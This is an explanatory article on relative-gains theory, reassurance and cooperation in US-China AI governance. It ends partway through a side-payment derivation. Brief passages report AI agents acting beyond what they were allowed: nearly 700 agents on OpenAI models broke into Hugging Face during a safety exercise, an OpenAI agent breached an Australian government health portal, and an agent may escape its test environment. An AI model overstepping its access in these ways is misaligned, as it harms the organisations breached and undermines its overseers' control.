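# Relative gains and signals of benign intent in international AI governance

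## What do relative gains and benign intent mean in talks about AI?

International AI governance is the body of agreements, institutions and informal understandings through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) together. As in arms control and trade policy, no authority above states can make a government keep its word. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that there is no common enforcer. A government that breaks an AI agreement therefore faces consequences only if other governments notice and are willing to act.

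This condition makes governments worry about who would gain more from a deal and how a stronger state would use its strength.

An absolute gain is what a state gets from an agreement, measured against having no agreement. A relative gain is what it gets compared with what a rival gets. Suppose that a deal to share AI research would be worth 10 to one state and 30 to another. Both make an absolute gain, but the first gains 20 less than the second. If the first state fears that the second will turn the extra wealth or know-how into military power, it may refuse the deal even though the deal would make it better off. Realists, who put power at the centre of world politics, expect anarchy, the absence of a world government, to keep states watching such gaps. Liberal institutionalists reply that states can enforce cooperation among themselves without a world government, and that exchange can leave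 everyone richer. Two states that cared only about relative gains would have nothing to negotiate, since whatever one won the other would lose. Most governments also care about other things, and theorists have written formulas for how much concern about relative gains cooperation can survive.

The worry about intent comes from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, even when it plans no attack. Cybersecurity is a clear example for AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that acquires such a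 system to find holes in its own networks also gains a way into everyone else's, and its neighbours can see that it has the system but not what it plans to do with it.

Capability is what a state could do, and intent is what it would choose to do. Theorists call a state's hidden disposition its type, which here means whether the state would exploit an advantage over others if it had one. Reassurance is an action or statement meant to make a rival more confident that the sender's type is benign.

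Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to a scenario in which the United States might acquire AI able to outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else. Other governments could fear that it would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could secure its preferred outcomes and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead is possible, because the holder would also have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. The fear could still be dangerous, since a government that expects to lose its sovereignty may prefer to strike first. A rival's fear depends on believing that AI can yield such an advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would want to use it to destroy the rival. The first two beliefs are about capability and the last is about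 intent. The more of these beliefs a rival doubts, the less reassurance it needs to refrain from preventive action.

The obvious way for a state to reassure others is to make a promise. Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to take, or not take, a future action, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold. In game theory, a promise is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. Real officials may believe a promise that fails this test or doubt one that passes it. Because hostile states can also make promises, much of the theory concerns costly signals, which are actions whose cost can distinguish benign senders from hostile ones.

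### A game between two states

The problem can be modeled as a game in which two states each choose whether to hold back from building the most dangerous AI systems or race to build them. Neither can see the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs below are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| Payoff to a state | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
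| It races | 3 | 2 |

If both states hold back, each gets 4, and a state that switched to racing would drop to 3. If both race, each gets 2, and a state that held back on its own would drop to 0. Neither state has a reason to switch in either case, so both outcomes are stable, though both states prefer the one where they hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants joint cooperation but will compete if it expects the other to compete. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does.

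Let *p* be the probability a state gives to the other state holding back. Its expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it races, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two peaceful states can therefore end up racing. A state that puts the chance at 60%, for example, expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it would much prefer that both hold back and thinks the other side will probably cooperate.

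A state's type, benign or hostile, determines its payoffs. Suppose a hostile state would get 5 from racing alone, because it would use its lead to dominate the other. It races whatever it expects its rival to do, since it gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival cannot see which payoffs the state has. If the rival believes that a benign state would hold back and a hostile one would race, then *p* is the probability that the state is benign, and reassurance has to raise it above two thirds. Each state has to reassure the other, because even a benign state will not hold back unless it trusts its rival.

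In the table, a state gets 4 if both states hold back. If it races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that cares only about its own total therefore prefers that both hold back. But a state that cares enough about relative gains prefers to be 3 ahead, so it behaves just like the hostile type even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Arguments like this are common in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* discusses the claim that the United States must not slow down because China won't, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The piece disputes the claim, arguing that China keeps pace only with American help. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful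 models while voicing their own concerns about the risks. Racing does not show whether each country wants to dominate, because two benign states would also race if they had failed to convince each other of their intent.

### Who leads, and by how much

The game treats its two players as equals, but the United States leads in AI and China is its closest rival. The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best American model had last been at or below the level of the best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The comparison includes models only up to December 2025.

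The better-known figures for 2026 compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. These figures can be used to compare China with the United States only because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the most advanced American models are closed.

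Four months is also a lenient figure. It treats an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The 8 points are about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The true gap may be larger still, according to Epoch AI. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the index can leave out some of the strongest closed models.

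*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skill of two Chinese open models with that of earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like the best models from four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warns against drawing inferences about any other capability, and it does not claim that open models will reproduce the large jump in hacking skill that two American models made in April 2026. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models' skill slightly.

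The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), independently reached similar numbers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and about as capable at cyber tasks as one from February. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scoring 91.4% to its 92.9%. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that the American lead had gone, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

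This helps to explain why the headlines of 2026 contradict each other. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and the model beat the top American models in a test of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that only 3% separated the two countries' best models, based on a single leaderboard where the scores were 81.1 and 83.4. The same month, Epoch AI estimated that the top open model was six to seven months behind on cyber capability. By late November, Tom's Hardware's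 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the overall gap might widen to nine months as American curbs on rented chips and new defences against copying took effect. That figure is a projection in the trade press and deserves less weight than the tests.

Roughly half a year seems the fairest estimate of the United States' lead over China in AI, though different methods give anywhere from four to nine months. This estimate covers only how released models perform on tests. It leaves out what either country keeps unreleased, how well its armed forces use AI, and its means to build the next generation. The gap is much larger in those means, as 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at about 16 times China's.

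The size of this gap complicates any talks on cooperation, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by the American broadcaster VOA. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side has reason to care about small relative gains because the United States could lose its lead to China.

### Why companies matter in a subject about states

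Every model in these comparisons came from a company, but the theory concerns governments' agreements and threats. Patell and Guest give several reasons why this mismatch matters less than it seems. Governments can buy what companies build, as they have long bought weapons, and the US Defense Department has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Ties between governments and AI companies may also grow closer as the technology becomes more important to national security.

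Even where a state's ties to its AI developers are loose, a rival may believe that they are close and act on that belief. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. These researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo only played a game, and it came from a London laboratory with an American parent company, so rivals appear to need little evidence to see a state behind a developer. Chinese observers would therefore take an American official's promise of restraint to cover companies that he may not control.

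Companies can also cause trouble between states without any government wanting it. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government affected by such a breach has to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. After their summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting such incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

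## When do relative gains stop states from cooperating?

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) gives the best-known account of why relative gains can stop states from cooperating. Grieco, a realist political scientist, was answering liberal institutionalists, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought institutions could solve much of the problem by exposing cheats. He argued that a state also has reason to fear a partner that keeps every promise but gains more from the deal and later uses its new strength against it. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their main aim is to avoid falling behind.

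### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote a formula for a state's utility, U, which is the value it places on a deal after taking the gap in gains into account:

U = V − k(W − V)

In this model, a state's utility from a deal is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If the state gains 6 and its partner gains 9, the state's utility is 6 − 3k, which is 3 at k = 1 and zero at k = 2. Once k exceeds 2, the state refuses the deal, giving up a gain of 6 to deny its partner a gain of 9. In general, a state refuses a deal that favours its partner once k exceeds V/(W − V), so more lopsided deals fail at lower values of k. A deal that gives one state 10 and its partner 30 fails once the first state's k exceeds one half.

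In Grieco's account, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains (k) is higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the subject is security, when the state's own power has been declining, and when the partner could easily turn its gains into influence in other fields. He put k above zero even between allies, since an ally can change sides.

Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula does not match Grieco's words. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to join an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining more. Taken literally, this means that any gap in a partner's favor is enough to make a state hold back. Lieshout's counterexample is a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, with k at 0.7. The gap is 35, so U = 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 for the first state. Under the formula, that state signs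 even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concluded that the formula was inadequate. But the example could equally be a reason to drop Grieco's stronger wording, because governments do sign lopsided deals, and it makes sense that the size of the gap should matter.

Lieshout's objection about the status quo is more serious. Grieco judged a deal by the gap it would open and neglected what would happen without it. Lieshout notes that a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The same applies in less desperate cases. Suppose that without the deal worth 6 to the state and 9 to its partner, the partner would gain 4 by pressing on alone and the state would gain nothing. Refusing then gives the state a utility of −4k, and signing gives it 6 − 3k, which is higher for every value of k. The advantage of signing grows as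 the state cares more about the gap. AI will keep advancing while governments negotiate, so a state that expects to fall further behind without a deal can have a strong relative-gains reason to sign.

### The Tokyo Round and the institutionalist reply

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round, world trade negotiations that ended in 1979. Besides cutting tariffs, the negotiators wrote codes on other trade barriers, such as government purchasing rules and technical standards. Grieco examined how the United States and the European Community carried out six of these codes, and found that they cooperated well under some and poorly under others. He argued that fear of cheating could not explain the difference, because the partners were the same under every code and had the same long future of trade ahead of them. He thought European worries about American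 relative gains explained it better.

Since the two sides were military allies, the finding suggests that relative gains can matter even where war is very unlikely. But six codes and one pair of partners make a small sample, and motives are hard to identify. A government that blocks foreign bids for public contracts may fear the other country's growing strength, or it may want to protect its own manufacturers.

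Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) is a central institutionalist work, argued in a later reply to Grieco that a government that cares only about its own gain will still bargain hard over shares, because a larger share is a larger gain. Hard bargaining is therefore weak evidence that a government cares about the gap between its gain and others' gains. Keohane accepted that relative gains matter in some conditions, especially when few states are involved and one could use its advantage against another. He also thought institutions could help with unequal gains as well as cheating, because they give governments better information about who is gaining what and a place to renegotiate the terms.

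The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often k is large. Nobody can observe k directly, and using a high k to explain a state's refusal to cooperate is circular if the refusal is the only evidence that k is high. Theorists have to specify in advance when k will be high.

### Two states, then many

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the problem is smaller with more than two.

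In a two-state assurance game, each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0. To represent concern for relative gains, each state values an outcome at its own payoff minus r times its rival's. At r = 0 it ignores the rival's payoff, and at r = 1 it cares only about the difference. Each state then values holding back together at 4 − 4r, but still values racing alone at 3 because its rival gets nothing. If its rival holds back, a state therefore does at least as well by holding back too only if 4 − 4r is at least 3, which means r can be at most 1/4.

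Above that limit the game changes character. At r = 1/2, for example, the payoffs become:

| Payoff to a state when r = 1/2 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 2 | −1.5 |
| It races | 3 | 1 |

Each state now does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 2 they each get if both hold back to the 1 they each get if both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is the game for every r between 1/4 and 1.

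Cooperation becomes harder well before r reaches 1/4. To cooperate, a state must be 67% confident of its rival's restraint at r = 0, 78% confident at r = 0.1, and 92% confident at r = 0.2. At r = 1/4, it would have to be certain. A modest concern about relative gains therefore makes reassurance much harder, even between two states that both want to cooperate.

Grieco's k and r measure the same concern on different scales, with r = k/(1 + k). Cooperation in the assurance game breaks down at k = 1/3, whereas the deal worth 6 and 9 holds until k = 2. The same two governments could therefore keep a somewhat unequal trade deal yet fail to agree on restraint that would benefit them equally, because racing alone lowers a state's own payoff by only 1 and its rival's by 4.

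Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game appears to be an exception only because the payoff for racing alone is almost as high as the payoff for joint restraint. If racing alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 3, joint restraint would survive until r, the weight on relative gains, reached 3/4.

Now suppose there are *n* equal states, and each makes a separate deal with every other. Each state spreads its concern evenly, so any one rival's payoff counts for r/(*n* − 1). A state that breaks a deal still loses 1 and its partner still loses 4, but the state now values the partner's loss at only 4r/(*n* − 1). It keeps the deal as long as r is no more than (*n* − 1)/4. That limit is 1/2 for three states and 1 for five. Among five equal states, even one that cared only about its relative position would keep its deals,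 because breaking one would leave it worse off relative to the three states outside that deal.

This calculation is simpler than Snidal's analysis, but its result goes in the same direction. In both, only two states cooperate while the others stand outside. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, criticises this feature of Snidal's model. The summary, which draws on its author's master's dissertation, argues that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit everyone at once.

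The assurance game supports the objection. Suppose that restraint is a single agreement among all *n* states, and that one state racing alone gets 3 and leaves every other state with 0. Each of its *n* − 1 rivals loses 4, and the racing state still weights each rival's loss by r/(*n* − 1). It therefore values their combined loss at 4r, however many rivals there are, and the limit on r stays at 1/4.

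| Number of equal states | Highest r at which separate deals between pairs survive | Highest r at which one agreement among all survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 |

Adding states therefore helps cooperation when a state can gain on only one rival at a time, but not when a single decision would put it ahead of all the others. Governments fear the second situation in a race to build the most powerful AI.

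Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also objected that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute amounts, and that the number of states now grows mainly when an existing state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions even as the number of states rises.

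Whether gains are measured as percentages or amounts matters a great deal for AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. If a deal gave each country additional computing power equal to China's current total, both would gain the same amount, but China's stock would double while America's would grow by about 6%. The American advantage would fall from about 16:1 to 8.5:1. American officials could accurately call this a large relative loss, and Chinese officials could just as accurately call it an equal split.

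### When a lead can be turned into force

Grieco and Snidal both treat concern about relative gains as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead traces it to the constraints that states face. In his account, states want only to do well themselves, but they worry about a rival's relative gains when the rival could later turn those gains into force without unacceptable losses.

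Suppose two states split something worth 40, so each holds 20. They consider an agreement that would give one state 6 and the other 9. The extra 3 would raise the second state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. The winner would take all 40, and both sides would suffer losses from the fighting.

If each side loses 5 by fighting, the stronger state expects 19 from attacking (60% of 40, minus 5). This is less than the 20 it already holds, so it stays at peace, and the weaker state can safely sign and keep its 6. If each side loses only 3 by fighting, the stronger state expects 21 and attacks. The weaker state expects 13 (40% of 40, minus 3). It has lost 7 by signing an agreement worth 6, so it should have refused. Neither state cares about the gap itself in either case, and the only difference between the cases is how much each side loses by fighting.

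The example assumes that the two states cannot avoid the war by bargaining. Once the stronger state can get 21 by fighting, both sides would prefer any division that leaves the weaker one with between 13 and 19 to a war. If the weaker state kept 19, it would lose only 1, and the original agreement would still leave it 5 better off. If the stronger state pushed it down to 13, the agreement would leave it 1 worse off. Whether the weaker state should sign therefore depends on how hard the stronger state will bargain later, and on whether the stronger state can credibly promise now to leave it with enough.

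*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual framing confuses more than it clarifies. When states divide a good, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other, and any goodwill or trade that follows is a dividend of the agreement. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever benefits came later. First place in AI is also a good of this kind, since only one country can hold it. Fewer accidents and better medicines are closer to dividends.

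In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon described cooperation as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheat has more to lose. But bargaining can be harder, because each state will live with the terms for longer and has more reason to hold out for better ones. A permanent limit on AI would therefore be especially hard to agree on, while a limit that expires after two years might be easier to agree on but harder to enforce near the end.

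### Does an AI lead grow and turn into power?

The Open University notes in its teaching material on relations between China and the United States that a government might give up gains in trade because it worries about the other's position in security. How far this applies to AI depends partly on whether a lead grows by itself. Lieshout's model assumes that each further gain in security is worth less to a state than the one before. The gains from an AI lead could instead grow if better systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. A small gap created by a deal today would then become a large one, and even a patient government would have reason to refuse the deal.

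Whether a lead has grown depends on how it is measured. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year and a rival is always seven months behind. When the leader is at 100, the rival is at about 67. A year later, they are at 200 and about 133. The gap has doubled from about 33 to 67, but the leader is still about 1.5 times as capable and the rival is still seven months behind. A lead compounds in a stronger sense only if the ratio or the delay also grows.

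So far the evidence does not show that leads in AI compound. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, the Chinese delay varied between four and 14 months, whereas a strongly compounding lead should have made it steadily longer. But this record is weak evidence about the future, because Chinese developers could learn from American models once they were public, and leads might start to compound only when AI systems do most of the research themselves. A government that expects this to happen soon has reason to care about gaps that would have seemed trivial in 2024.

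A lead also matters more if civilian AI has military uses, as it does in cybersecurity. Lieshout's model borrows the economist Kenneth Boulding's rule that a state can use less of its strength the further from home it operates. That rule applies far less to cyberattacks than to armies, so distance offers little protection against them.

Other military uses take longer. An army that wants to use a better language model still needs good data, secure networks, weapons that can act on the model's output and officers who know when to ignore it. A six-month lead could be gone before any of this is in place. But rivals may react before they see how well the army can turn its technical lead into military power, as the response of Chinese military researchers to AlphaGo suggests.

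Powell's condition also requires that a state be able to use force without suffering too much itself, which nuclear weapons make less likely. If the United States or China used an AI lead to attack the other directly, it would risk nuclear retaliation, and a better AI model would not make that risk acceptable unless it could also stop the retaliation. Sabotage, espionage and economic pressure would do much less harm to the country using them. Powell's reasoning suggests that the two governments should worry most about AI gains that help with these, and much less about gains whose only military use would be in an all-out war. It also suggests that better cyber defences could make agreement easier, because they would reduce what a rival could do with its lead.

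### Does it matter that there are 193 states?

If the 193 members of the United Nations were all equal and made separate deals, the limit on r would be 192/4, or 48. Since r cannot exceed 1, relative gains would never stop an agreement. This does not describe AI, where the United States leads and China is its only close rival.

Whether concern about relative gains stops a deal depends on how a state divides that concern among the others. If a share *s* of it falls on one rival, a separate deal with that rival survives as long as r is no more than 1/(4*s*). If the United States directed 90% of its concern at China and spread the other 10% across 191 countries, the limit for a deal with China would be about 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that applies when only two states exist. The problem would disappear only if China's share fell to a quarter or less. Snidal allowed for this, writing that relative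 gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central actors.

The larger number is more accurate for most other pairs of countries. If Kenya and Brazil agreed to share tools for testing AI models, neither would have much reason to fear that the other would use them to become dominant. Lieshout argues that large differences in capability also make states less sensitive to gaps in gains. This would help explain why the United States can share AI with a small country more easily than with China, even if the small country gains more in percentage terms. A small gain would not turn that country into a rival, whereas China is close enough that it might overtake the United States.

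Relative gains can also stop states from joining agreements with many members, because the benefits may reach their main rival. American officials might accept Kenya getting a technology but oppose a global programme that also supplied it to China. A smaller state that makes essential chip-making equipment or hosts large data centres can change the balance between the two leaders, so each leader has reason to care which side it joins. The number of states whose gains matter is probably two for deals about the most capable models, somewhat higher for deals about the chip supply chain, and much higher for deals about ordinary uses.

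### Does shared danger make gaps matter less?

AI probably makes states more sensitive to gaps than most technologies do. The United States and China meet almost every condition that Grieco thought would raise this sensitivity, k. They are long-standing rivals, security is at stake, and an advantage in a general-purpose technology can spread to many fields. Grieco's point about declining power may apply to both countries at once, because American officials fear that their lead is shrinking, while Chinese officials could fear that limits on chips will leave them permanently behind.

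The risk of an AI accident can make states more willing to cooperate, because an accident could harm everyone, including the country that is ahead. Suppose that if either state races, both suffer an expected loss of D from accidents. A state that races alone now gets 3 − D, and its rival gets −D. Holding back remains a state's best reply to a rival that holds back as long as r is at most (1 + D)/(4 + D). This limit is 1/4 without accident risk, 1/2 if D is 2, and 2/3 if D is 5.

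States also need less trust to cooperate when they share a danger. When D is 2, a state that ignores its rival's payoff will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too, down from 67% before. At r = 1/4, the threshold falls from 100% to 60%.

This argument has limits. The limit on r never quite reaches 1, however large D becomes, because an equal loss doesn't change the ranking, and a state that cares only about its ranking will accept any risk that its rival shares equally. Racing also remains the best reply to racing in this version of the game, because one state racing is enough to create the danger. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one puts D at 5 and the other puts it at zero, the second will see the first as a competitor trying to slow it down.

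The danger may also be unequal. A leading state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's might think the main risk comes from the rival catching up carelessly. It would then want the rival to stop but see less reason to do so itself. The argument works only if each government thinks its own racing is dangerous too.

Accidents are the easiest subject for agreement. A report that an AI agent has escaped its test environment helps the other side prepare and, if it leaves out technical details, reveals little that the other side could use to gain power. This fits with the decision by the United States and China in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments had far less to lose from it than from sharing models or limiting development.

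Limits on development are harder to agree on because they affect the leader's advantage even when they bind both sides equally. Suppose that both countries agree to stop at a fixed level of capability. The leader gets there first, and a rival seven months behind catches up seven months later, which the leader may regard as a large relative loss. If both instead stop wherever they are on the day they sign, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the agreement lasts, so the rival has reason to refuse. Two governments that are equally afraid of an accident can therefore agree that they should stop but disagree about where.

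## How do AI forums with many members handle unequal gains?

Most international meetings on AI include the United States, China and dozens of governments that have little hope of catching up with either. Those governments also care about unequal gains, though they fear dependence more than attack. Organisers have dealt with these concerns by writing texts that commit nobody to much, offering side payments to countries that stand to gain less, forming rival clubs that exclude the main competitor, or keeping to narrow topics where unequal gains matter little.

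### Weak texts, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm and promised to work together on the risks. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety, but China did not. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused less on danger and more on investment and access. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, endorsed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

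India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and made wider access to AI its central theme. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, whose initiatives were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States evidently did not have to change its position to endorse the declaration.

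*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Governments coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, and collaborate when they do something together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. The Seoul statement and most of the summits' other texts were coordination.

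Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), helps to explain why weak agreements attract signatures. For a state with k = 3, a deal worth 6 to itself and 9 to its partner has a utility of 6 − 9 = −3. If the negotiators shrink the deal to a tenth of its size, the gains become 0.6 and 0.9 and the utility becomes −0.3, so the state still does slightly worse by signing. But a government that refuses to sign looks unreasonable. If avoiding that is worth 0.5 to the state, it signs the weak deal, for a total utility of 0.2, and still refuses the strong one, which would give it a total of −2.5.

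A weak text therefore eases the fear that signing will help a rival. But it does not change the existing gap, and it cannot reassure a government that sees a harmless text as the first step towards a binding one. The United States seems to have been such a government in 2026. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States alone pushed back at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva that July, when it could have treated the event as a gesture with few consequences. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" there, and CSIS took him to be sceptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules.

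President Trump went further on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. With Chinese President Xi Jinping in the chair, he told the plenary that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that might control or stifle superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) links the remark to his earlier warnings that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, which is a relative-gains objection. The longer quotation in The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, also supports a simpler reading, that he was concerned about growth. Trump called AI "almost completely good", credited it with extraordinary growth and said he did not want to destroy its potential. A government that expects regulation to reduce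 its growth will object even without a rival, so the speech alone does not show how much the gap with China matters to him.

APEC has 21 member economies and no power to bind them. Observers had expected China to use its chairmanship to promote AI regulation, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). But on AI, the 23 points issued by the summit's leaders contained only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussions, so there was no commitment for any leader to refuse. The leaders also issued the points as a "vision" rather than a joint declaration.

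### What governments asked the United Nations for

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

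The panel had three months to write its first report. It released a preliminary version about a week before presenting its work in Geneva in July, with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). It also cautioned that governments need evidence to govern AI but may not get it until too late (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). Every government can read the report, so it gives none of them a technical advantage over the others. Its findings may still favour one side in an argument. For example, a warning about the most capable systems strengthens the case of those who want the country that builds them to slow down.

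The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Donmez's (2026) report from the opening day, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, cites higher figures from one of the co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who said 170 countries and more than 4,000 people were attending. On either count, the Dialogue included most of the 193 UN members, far more than had come to Bletchley.

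Before the meeting, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics and civil society. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first.

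The split is easy to exaggerate, because a government could choose both safety and capacity-building. The questionnaire, which OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, asked respondents to pick up to four themes for urgent action, and their choices did not show how strongly they cared about each one. Most UN members also have no company near the frontier of AI, so a count of governments probably reflects the views of countries that want access more than those of the two that lead.

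Even so, the result matches what delegates said at the meeting. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, argued that developing countries lack the means to assess AI systems, audit their security and set standards, and that AI agents have widened the gap. 王 and 陈 (2026) report his talk in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a dispatch by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Song also promoted China's own capacity-building work and open models as a remedy.

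These countries have a different worry about relative gains from the one Grieco had in mind. Kenya may well fear that foreign companies will set the price of services its hospitals and ministries come to depend on, and that foreign officials will write the rules. It has little reason to fear that the United States will use a few more points of economic growth to attack it. An equal seat in Geneva gives Kenya only a little more say over the rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that a senior official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

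### Paying the state that gains less

If governments cannot agree on equal rules, those that gain more can compensate those that gain less. Return to the state with k = 3 that refuses a deal worth 6 to itself and 9 to its partner. Now let the partner hand over an amount *s*. The state's gain rises to 6 + *s* and the partner's falls to 9 − *s*, which shrinks the gap from 3 to 3 − 2*s*. The state's utility becomes:

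U = (6 + s) − 3(3 − 2s) = −3 + 7s

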